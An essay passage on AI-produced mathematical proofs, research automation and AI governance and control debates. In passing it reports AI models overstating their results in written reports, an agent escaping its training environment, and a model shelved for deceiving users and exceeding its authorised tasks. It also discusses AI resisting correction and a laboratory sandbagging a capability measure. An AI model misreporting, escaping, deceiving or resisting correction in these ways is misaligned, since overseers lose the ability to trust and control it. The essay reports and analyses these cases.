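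People did even less on the invariant subspace problem, which Claude settled on 2 December. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that move every point of a space in a regular way, such as by stretching or rotating it. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every such rule, on the standard kind of infinite-dimensional space, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Claude constructed one that does not, described in a five-page paper. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it.

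These accounts leave out much of what people contributed. People asked the questions, wrote the literature that the models learned from, built Lean, the language in which computers checked the proofs, and chose which problems to use computing power on. But human mathematicians also benefited from existing literature and good questions, and nobody credits Valiant with proving the conjecture he made. By the profession's ordinary standards, Alpöge is a co-discoverer, and Anthropic's staff in the other two cases were closer to editors.

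### Proofs that nobody has read

If AI makes a discovery and nobody understands it, people may not be much better off. Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed within a day that every step was valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). But when Alpöge tried to write it in ordinary mathematical language, it ran past 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

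De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share, follow and learn from, and by that standard Alpöge and Claude had proved nothing. Their complaint is reasonable even if their definition is too strict. Mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely because they expected it to need ideas that would help elsewhere, and they can't learn any such ideas from an argument they can't follow.

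"Empty" seems too strong, though, because mathematicians had written hundreds of papers on what follows if the hypothesis is true, and all those results became theorems on the day the proof passed its checks. The proof also quickly became more readable. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists what people did in the next ten days, mostly with AI. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic cut the code to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, directed three AI systems as they wrote a 265-page explanation. Jimmie Adriazola produced a 73-page account that marks which steps are still taken on trust.

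Human experts have caught up with an AI proof before. When AI proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in October, they worked through the argument, and one called the implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Specialists should find the five pages on invariant subspaces even easier to absorb. Whether people learn from a machine's proof seems to depend on how well someone writes it up, and companies racing to announce results have little reason to spend time on the writing. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago complained that the October papers contained tremendous ideas but were "atrociously written" and gave too little credit to earlier work.

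Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks mathematicians should now put their effort into explanation. In his slides *Math 2.0* (2026), he argues that journals, prizes and careers developed when proofs were scarce. Being first to solve a problem was then a fair sign that someone had advanced the subject, but it no longer is now that proofs are plentiful. He would rather reward people for finding the right proof of a result, teaching it and fitting it into the rest of mathematics. But Rubinstein and the others also used AI to draft their explanations, so AI may soon take over this work as well. According to McBurnett, Tao considers AI's record at explaining mathematics mixed so far, because it explains trivial points at length and covers the interesting ones too quickly.

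Altman had cited a proof as an example of the Renaissance he wanted, but Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, compares the change in mathematics to industrialization. "We are moving to an industrial era," he said in October, meaning that mathematics would become much larger in scale, with fewer lone geniuses. He expects exciting things from this but also thinks that some things are being lost.

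### The young mathematicians

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed mathematicians without permanent jobs, including graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate). *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) reports 268 replies from nearly 60 institutions, mostly American, received between 17 September and 8 October. About 70 per cent of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics in the previous couple of months.

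Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, cites further figures from the survey's charts as "what a dying field looks like". Only 9 per cent of respondents thought their chances of staying had risen. AI had made 77 per cent feel less motivated to do research and 10 per cent feel more motivated. Among those who used it for research, 55 per cent disliked doing so and 31 per cent enjoyed it.

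The survey cannot support a conclusion that strong. Brandenberger and colleagues spread it through colleagues, department mailing lists and group chats, so nobody knows how many people saw it and did not answer, or whether those people were less worried. They call it an informal temperature check and warn that their own opinions may have affected the questions and their choice of groups to contact. The main question recorded only the direction of change, so a student whose chance of staying fell from 90 to 85 per cent counts the same as one who has started applying to banks. People who expect to leave also often stay. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and there is no particular reason to think the release reassured them.

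In written answers, one student admitted asking AI to digest papers instead of struggling through them, and found the struggle harder each time. Several had stopped telling others about unfinished work because they feared someone would give the problem to a model and publish first. Another felt insulted when professors handed over AI proofs to check, because it lowered the student's role "from collaborator to machine checker". Cory Doctorow would call this a reverse centaur, even though no factory or quota is involved. One respondent pointed out that $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor would cost a university much less than the $40,000 a year it pays a postdoc.

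Others were glad of the help because they got stuck less often, understood papers faster and spent less time on routine steps. One of them had noticed the same problem that Doshi and Hauser found in stories: "If you're given 5 ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a 6th". Another did not mind AI taking over discovery at the frontier: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine". This person has what Altman promised, but only because they love knowledge for its own sake, which most employers will not pay for.

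Many senior mathematicians expect AI to leave them more to explore, not less. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, argues that even if AI solved every problem in the Langlands programme, a vast set of conjectures that connects number theory with other fields, this would not finish off number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish off chemistry. Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, believes that AI already produces beautiful new ideas and that researchers must get used to being unable to keep up, but still concludes that many more mathematicians will be needed.

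They may well be right about mathematics, since its problems are endless and Tao points out that most of those at the frontier remain unsolved. But universities won't necessarily pay more people to work on them. Demand for mathematicians depends on what they can add to AI's work, and Tao also observes that users increasingly need no special expertise to get a solution. This puts mathematicians in the position of the bookkeepers who lost the advisory work and kept the data entry. An amateur with an AI subscription can now settle a question that once took a doctorate. This extends what ordinary people can do, but doctoral students who spent five years acquiring the same ability have reason to welcome it less.

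Some of the optimists also worry about what AI could do to mathematics. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career" and has used it to prove new theorems, but he fears that something valuable may be destroyed before mathematicians act to protect it. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, says his generation has a responsibility to protect the ideas of students and postdocs and to recognise their contributions. Maggi (2026), in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*, describes a dark age in which scientific output rises spectacularly at first while independent human science declines. An early rise in discoveries would therefore not be enough to show that AI had brought a new Renaissance.

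### OpenAI's research intern

AI is unusually well suited to proofs because, according to Tao, a computer can check whether a proof is correct, the work needs no laboratory, and there is a huge literature to learn from. Most research lacks at least one of these advantages, so AI's success in mathematics may not be a good guide to how it will do in other fields.

OpenAI says it has made progress more widely. Altman said at DevDay that the company had an AI research intern and had reached that goal a few weeks earlier, within its one-year deadline. Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, then told the audience that the company's models complete more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help, as Constantin reports. She added that the models had helped solve over 100 mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

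A third is a large share for tasks that would each take a researcher a whole day, and two years earlier it would have been close to zero. But carrying out a defined task is only one part of research. Somebody also has to decide that the task is worth doing and notice when its result makes the next one pointless. The figure also depends on which tasks OpenAI counted, and the two-thirds that the models failed or needed help with may include the most important ones.

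Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised and that the models had never seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both wrote reports that made their results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of their ability to invent.

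Epoch AI published this test on 7 October, the day after OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical results. The contrast is probably due to how long it takes to find out that an idea is wrong. A model can discard a thousand bad proofs in the time it takes to try one new training method, because each method needs a slow, expensive experiment. Experiments in chemistry and medicine are even slower. The test covers a single problem, and both models have since had successors, so the gap may not last.

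OpenAI's term "intern" seems about right for now. AI does many of the jobs that a senior researcher would give a beginner, and someone experienced has to read its reports skeptically. Experienced researchers will be harder to find if laboratories stop training human interns, the way some firms now hire fewer beginners.

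## Who would decide and who would gain

The fullest objection to Altman's comparison so far is Christopher Koopman's essay in *Fortune* of 9 October 2026. Koopman focuses on who would be in charge of AI and says little about its effects on skills or research. He thinks the plan Altman took to the UN would give power to the wrong people. Koopman runs the Abundance Institute, an American non-profit that favours light rules for new technologies, so his conclusion is unsurprising, but most of his reasons are historical claims that anyone can check.

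### Koopman's case against a new Renaissance

Koopman starts with living standards. He treasures Michelangelo's *David* and Leonardo's notebooks, but says that frescos did nothing for a poor child's cold feet. He thinks the Industrial Revolution, which Altman describes as upheaval and disarray, began the greatest improvement in material life in history.

He attributes the difference between the periods to who held power. In the Renaissance, patrons decided what artists and inventors made, and used their power to enrich their own palaces and churches. He argues that industry moved power to ordinary people through democracy, individual rights and the freedom to innovate. Leonardo drew a flying machine at a prince's court, and two bicycle mechanics from Dayton, Ohio, built one 400 years later.

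He says the international rules that Altman and other AI chiefs now want would "cement the power of existing companies" and give officials new power. The companies and officials would together be the new patrons, deciding what people may make and who may see it.

Koopman is right about prosperity, as records of wages and child deaths show, but that only partly answers Altman. Altman was describing how life feels, and he used the Renaissance to stand for creativity and agency and the Industrial Revolution to stand for upheaval and people treated as cogs. A mill worker in 1890 could buy far more than her great-grandmother, but she might still spend the day working at a pace somebody else had set. Altman can't dismiss income altogether, though, because a woman who can't feed her children has very little agency.

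The step about power is weaker. British wages began to rise decades before most working men could vote. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about sixty years after the usual end date for the Industrial Revolution. If Koopman extends the period that far, it also includes the factory acts, legal trade unions, state schools and city sewers, which did much to spread the gains but which he doesn't mention.

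Even his examples depended heavily on princes and governments. He points out that from 1857, working people could see a full-size cast of the *David* after their shifts, in the gas-lit galleries of London's new South Kensington Museum. The Grand Duke of Tuscany had given the cast to Queen Victoria, who gave it to the museum, which the state owned. The Wrights spent years suing other aircraft makers over their patents, until the American government pressed the industry to share them in 1917.

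*How the Glorious Revolution crushed the NIMBYs*, in Works in Progress, offers better support for Koopman. Kara Dimitruk and Ben Southwood argue that England grew because the revolution of 1688 removed many vetoes that had held the economy back for centuries. If so, AI rules that gave many parties a veto could also hold back growth. But Parliament overrode the English vetoes, passing thousands of acts for roads, canals and the enclosure of common land, and many of the villagers who lost their commons had no vote. This history supports a government that can act quickly, but it also shows that people whom that government doesn't represent may lose out.

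### Rules that protect large firms

Koopman's worry about regulation doesn't depend on his account of history. If a law required a $20 million safety assessment for every new model, a company with yearly sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its sales on each assessment. A start-up that had raised $40 million would spend half its money on one before it had a customer, so the large company might well lobby for the law.

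Altman's July article in the *Financial Times* lends some support to this suspicion. He proposed a forum led by the United States that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). A country outside the forum would presumably have to do without the best models or build its own. That is quite close to patronage, since a few rich institutions would decide who gets the means to do research.

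According to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Altman called in February for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't turn civil nuclear material into weapons. The treaty behind those inspections offers countries help with nuclear power if they agree not to build nuclear weapons. Koopman could cite this precedent as easily as Altman, because the treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down but also let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it.

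By September Altman had added a safeguard, telling the Security Council that the standards should not lock in existing companies and should leave room for newcomers and for developers of open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Governments can write such rules, as California did in its 2025 law on advanced AI, which reserves its heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. But exempting small firms reduces safety if one of them can build a dangerous model, so a regulator has to choose how much safety to give up for the sake of competition.

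Koopman doesn't consider that AI might concentrate power even if there were no rules. Renaissance printing shows how well free entry can work, since book prices fell whenever another printer set up in a city. But a printer needed only a press, some type and a room, whereas a company that wants to train a leading AI model needs billions of dollars' worth of chips. Individual inventors couldn't afford those even if every safety rule were removed. They could build on an open model, but they would depend on a rich company or government choosing to release one.

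### What Altman asked the Security Council for

Altman gave the Council three principles. As worded in Xinhua's English report, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), they are that people must stay at the centre of decisions about AI, that the benefits of science and growth should be "by people and for people", and that AI should empower individuals to realise their potential.

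His practical requests were narrower. According to 凤凰网, he wanted common standards for measuring what a model can do, assessing its risks, judging whether its safeguards are adequate and keeping meaningful human oversight as it acts more on its own. Countries could then compare evidence and check one another's compliance. He also asked for fast, accurate reports of AI incidents, and for secure channels for governments and operators of systems such as power grids to warn each other of new weaknesses. Each government would decide how to write the standards into its own law.

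Most of the standards Altman described deal with loss of human control, one of his two dangers. For the other, concentration of power, he stated a principle but proposed almost no way to enforce it. Stanciuc reports him saying that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to "impose their worldview on everyone else". Laboratory tests can show whether a model hides what it is doing, but not whether its owner has four-fifths of the market or has become too useful for a government to offend. Governments usually deal with such problems through competition law, taxes or public ownership, none of which the standards include.

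Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments accountable to their people must shape them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had made a similar complaint in Geneva at the UN's first global dialogue on governing AI, saying that an experiment was being run on societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). OpenAI is one of the companies running it, so Altman's agreement matters, but it commits OpenAI to rather little until a government acts.

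Trump had rejected global AI rules the day before. At the Council meeting his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The United States can veto any Security Council resolution, so its opposition rules out binding action there for now. That opposition also undercuts OpenAI's plan, because *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which the company published two days before Altman spoke, has a section headed "The United States should lead".

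Other governments were more willing but wanted different things. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with the AI companies that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He promised to make a single set of global safety standards central to Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, warned against cliques and "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open models, as China does. A forum led by Washington that supplied AI to its members would be the sort of clique Fu warned against.

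Koopman's armies of international bureaucrats are therefore some way off. The companies could make rules among themselves sooner, but customers and voters would have no say in them. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

### Pledges, prices and shares

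In April, Altman (2026) committed OpenAI in *Our principles* to resisting the concentration of power and to giving everyone access to AI and a say in key decisions through democratic processes. He added that governments may need "new economic models" so that everyone can share in the value AI creates. He also listed steam engines among the technologies that gave people more capability and agency, though five months later he used the Industrial Revolution, which they powered, as his image of disarray.

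In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed a tax to share wealth. Every large company would pay 2.5 per cent of its market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land. All American adults would split the proceeds equally, and he thought each could get about $13,500 a year within a decade. If a company issued new shares to pay the tax, citizens who kept theirs would together own about 22 per cent of it after ten years (1 − 0.975¹⁰).

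Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. At 2.5 per cent, it would owe $12.5 billion, or $50 for each of America's roughly 250 million adults. The scheme would make a real difference to people's incomes only if it applied to the whole economy, so no company could carry it out alone.

In the same spirit, the policy paper of April 2026 suggested a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, heavier taxes on capital as income moves away from wages, and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay. These measures would give people who are not rich some share in the Renaissance, but they all depend on legislatures or on employers other than OpenAI. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pushes “people-first” AI policy as scrutiny of leadership grows* (2026) reported the paper alongside an investigation by *The New Yorker* into whether Altman could be trusted to deliver on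 such commitments, a question that would matter less if they were law.

OpenAI's record is best on access, which it controls. ChatGPT has a free version, and the $20 plan now includes a dot. The Pro 500 plan costs 25 times as much. A family can pay for more than most Renaissance families could, but a bank can buy far more. Even the $20 plan takes a tenth of the income of somebody in a poor country who earns $200 a month.

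Access to AI also doesn't give people ownership or a vote. A subscriber can ask ChatGPT for almost anything, but she has no share in the profits and no say when OpenAI changes the model, the price or the rules. In the same essay, Altman admits that OpenAI may sometimes have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". That is sensible, since a tool that helps everyone may also help someone make a pathogen. But OpenAI would make that decision, unless a government made it first.

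OpenAI's ownership has moved away from the original idea of a nonprofit. Altman explained that idea in 2017 by saying, "We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him in arguing that the nonprofit should keep control of OpenAI, which OpenAI had planned to end. OpenAI partly conceded. After it reorganised in October 2025, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation held about 26 per cent of the business and could appoint its board, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

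ThePrint's *What are Sam Altman’s current plans for ‘phase 3’ of OpenAI?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI filed to sell shares to the public while Altman and Pachocki were writing that they did not want power to concentrate in the hands of developers. A public sale lets more people own part of the company, but the richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine-tenths of household-owned shares, so most of the gains would probably go to them.

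The Foundation's stake, worth about $130 billion at the October 2025 valuation, is the largest thing OpenAI has set aside for everyone else. It could pay for a lot of medicine. It also fits the definition of patronage better than anything Koopman mentions, because the Foundation's unelected board will choose which diseases and researchers to support. Renaissance patronage also supported good causes, such as Florence's foundling hospital.

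Altman defends OpenAI's spending as serving universal prosperity. He concedes that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, but argues that building plenty of data centres will make AI cheap. In November 2025 he put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its sales were running at about $20 billion a year. He may be right about prices if several companies build at this scale and compete. But investors will expect to recover their money from customers, and hardly any newcomer could raise as much.

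### Unions and the left

Trade unions ask for bargaining power, which OpenAI's plans mostly leave out. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, published a programme for AI that calls for stronger collective bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, and a role for workers in research and development. A wealth fund would pay a call-centre worker a dividend, but only a union contract or a law could stop her employer from using software to score every sentence she speaks.

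The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders went further the same month, in a report by his committee staff. He proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and seats for workers on the boards of large firms. The report's estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years deserves little weight, because the staff got it by asking ChatGPT which tasks AI could do. But the proposals don't depend on that estimate, and the shorter week is close to what OpenAI suggested six months later. The two differ most over board seats, because Sanders would give workers a say in company decisions as well as the money and time that OpenAI would share.

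Neither kind of bargaining would help everyone. Unions represent people who have jobs, and so far AI seems to have hurt mainly people whom firms never hired. Freelance illustrators have no employer to bargain with. The handloom weavers petitioned and went on strike, but they could not stop customers from buying cheaper cloth.

A more theoretical argument on the left concerns whether growth still reaches workers at all. Morozov (2026), in *Max Weber in Silicon Valley?*, examines the idea of "political capitalism". The sociologist Dylan Riley and the historian Robert Brenner borrowed the term from Max Weber to describe profits that firms secure through political power. Riley and Brenner think capitalists could once offer a bargain in which their own wealth came first but paid for investment and growth that eventually benefited workers too. They argue that low returns on new investment since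 1973 have ended that bargain, and that firms look to the state for profits instead.

The AI boom is an awkward case for socialists, because companies are investing more than ever. But they share Koopman's suspicion that large firms want the government on their side to increase their profits. Koopman would respond by giving governments less to do, while socialists would give the public more control of the firms. Altman's position is between the two. He wants private companies to build AI and governments to set standards and distribute the proceeds, which works only if governments stay strong enough to overrule the companies.

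### "If we get this right"

All these arguments about who should decide are based on the assumption that some person will. Altman's condition at DevDay addresses the possibility that people lose control of AI itself. "We could lose control of the future to AI," he told the Council. In an interview on 18 November, he said this could happen by accident or by design and called deliberately handing over control a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

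If AI systems could resist correction, neither historical period would be a guide. Power looms ruined weavers, but they could not resist human control, and when Parliament shortened the working day, the looms stopped at the new hour. Life improved later in the Industrial Revolution because people could see what had gone wrong and change it, through strikes, votes, drains and schools. With AI that resisted correction, people might suffer the kind of harm seen in the early decades without being able to repair it. A Renaissance in Altman's sense would also be impossible, because it consists of people deciding more for themselves. People might instead be something like well-treated dependants, living comfortably with excellent medicine and music.

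Reducing one of Altman's two dangers can also increase the other. The surest way to stop power from concentrating is to let many people have the most capable models, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Keeping dangerous models in a few closely guarded laboratories makes them easier to control but gives those laboratories a great deal of power. The standards Altman wants would have to balance these dangers. He says they should suit both open and closed developers, but that doesn't settle what the balance should be.

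The condition became a more practical concern in 2026. Two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, another agent escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was training it, and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. On 28 September, the day before DevDay, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether it does what people intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived users and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

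Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra counts in OpenAI's favour. The company had promised the UN that it would slow down when necessary, and within a week it gave up a product that it could have sold. But ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week after first calling for a slower pace. OpenAI also made the decision about Astra alone, using its own tests and standards. If it had released the model, the public might never have learned that the release had been in question.

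OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing what they find. This is a real improvement on OpenAI assessing itself, but the assessors are there by invitation. A regulator could order OpenAI to stop a release, and they cannot.

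### Limits on AI's lead over people

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all the leading laboratories accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives the wish to "maximize human empowerment" as the reason both for these limits and for continuing to build AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" if building it meant that people lost control of what happens to them.

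Their argument applies to AI with good aims as well as bad ones. Even if a system is perfectly aligned with what people want, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", according to the post quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). People can't really approve a decision if they can't follow the reasons for it, and the bookkeeper who signs whatever her dot produces has the same problem on a small scale.

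Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories keep to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. It says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, thought Altman's alarm read like satire because he is one of the few people who could do something about it.

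Downes is right about the post as it stands, but a limit that can be changed can still constrain a laboratory if somebody else decides when to change it. Road speed limits have changed many times, and drivers are still bound by them. Altman partly answers Landymore by saying that a laboratory that stops alone will fall behind less careful ones. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

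Any shared limit needs a shared measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a "model IQ". Perplexity measures how badly a text surprises a model. The model reads the text one word at a time (strictly, one fragment of a word at a time) and gives a probability to each word that might come next. If it gave the words that actually came the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

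perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a text has two words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen each word from four equally likely ones. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is exact and takes little compute to calculate, and it has fallen steadily as models have improved.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. It is also easy to game. A laboratory near the limit could leave some text like that in the test out of its training data, making a powerful model look weaker than it is. He also thought a cap on perplexity would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning,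 in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make an agent much better at finishing a job without making it better at predicting text.

Using perplexity to limit AI's lead over *people* raises another difficulty. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even quite small language models at guessing the next word. By this measure, AI overtook us years ago, when it could barely do arithmetic. Perplexity may show how fast models are improving, but somebody would still have to work out which score marks the point where people can no longer supervise them.

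Anthropic has meanwhile set its own limits, based on time. Dario Amodei announced on the day of OpenAI's post that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. From now on it will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones. Landymore notes that Amodei had earlier called for 60 days. Two weeks gives people little time to decide anything, but outsiders can check a waiting period much more easily than a perplexity score.
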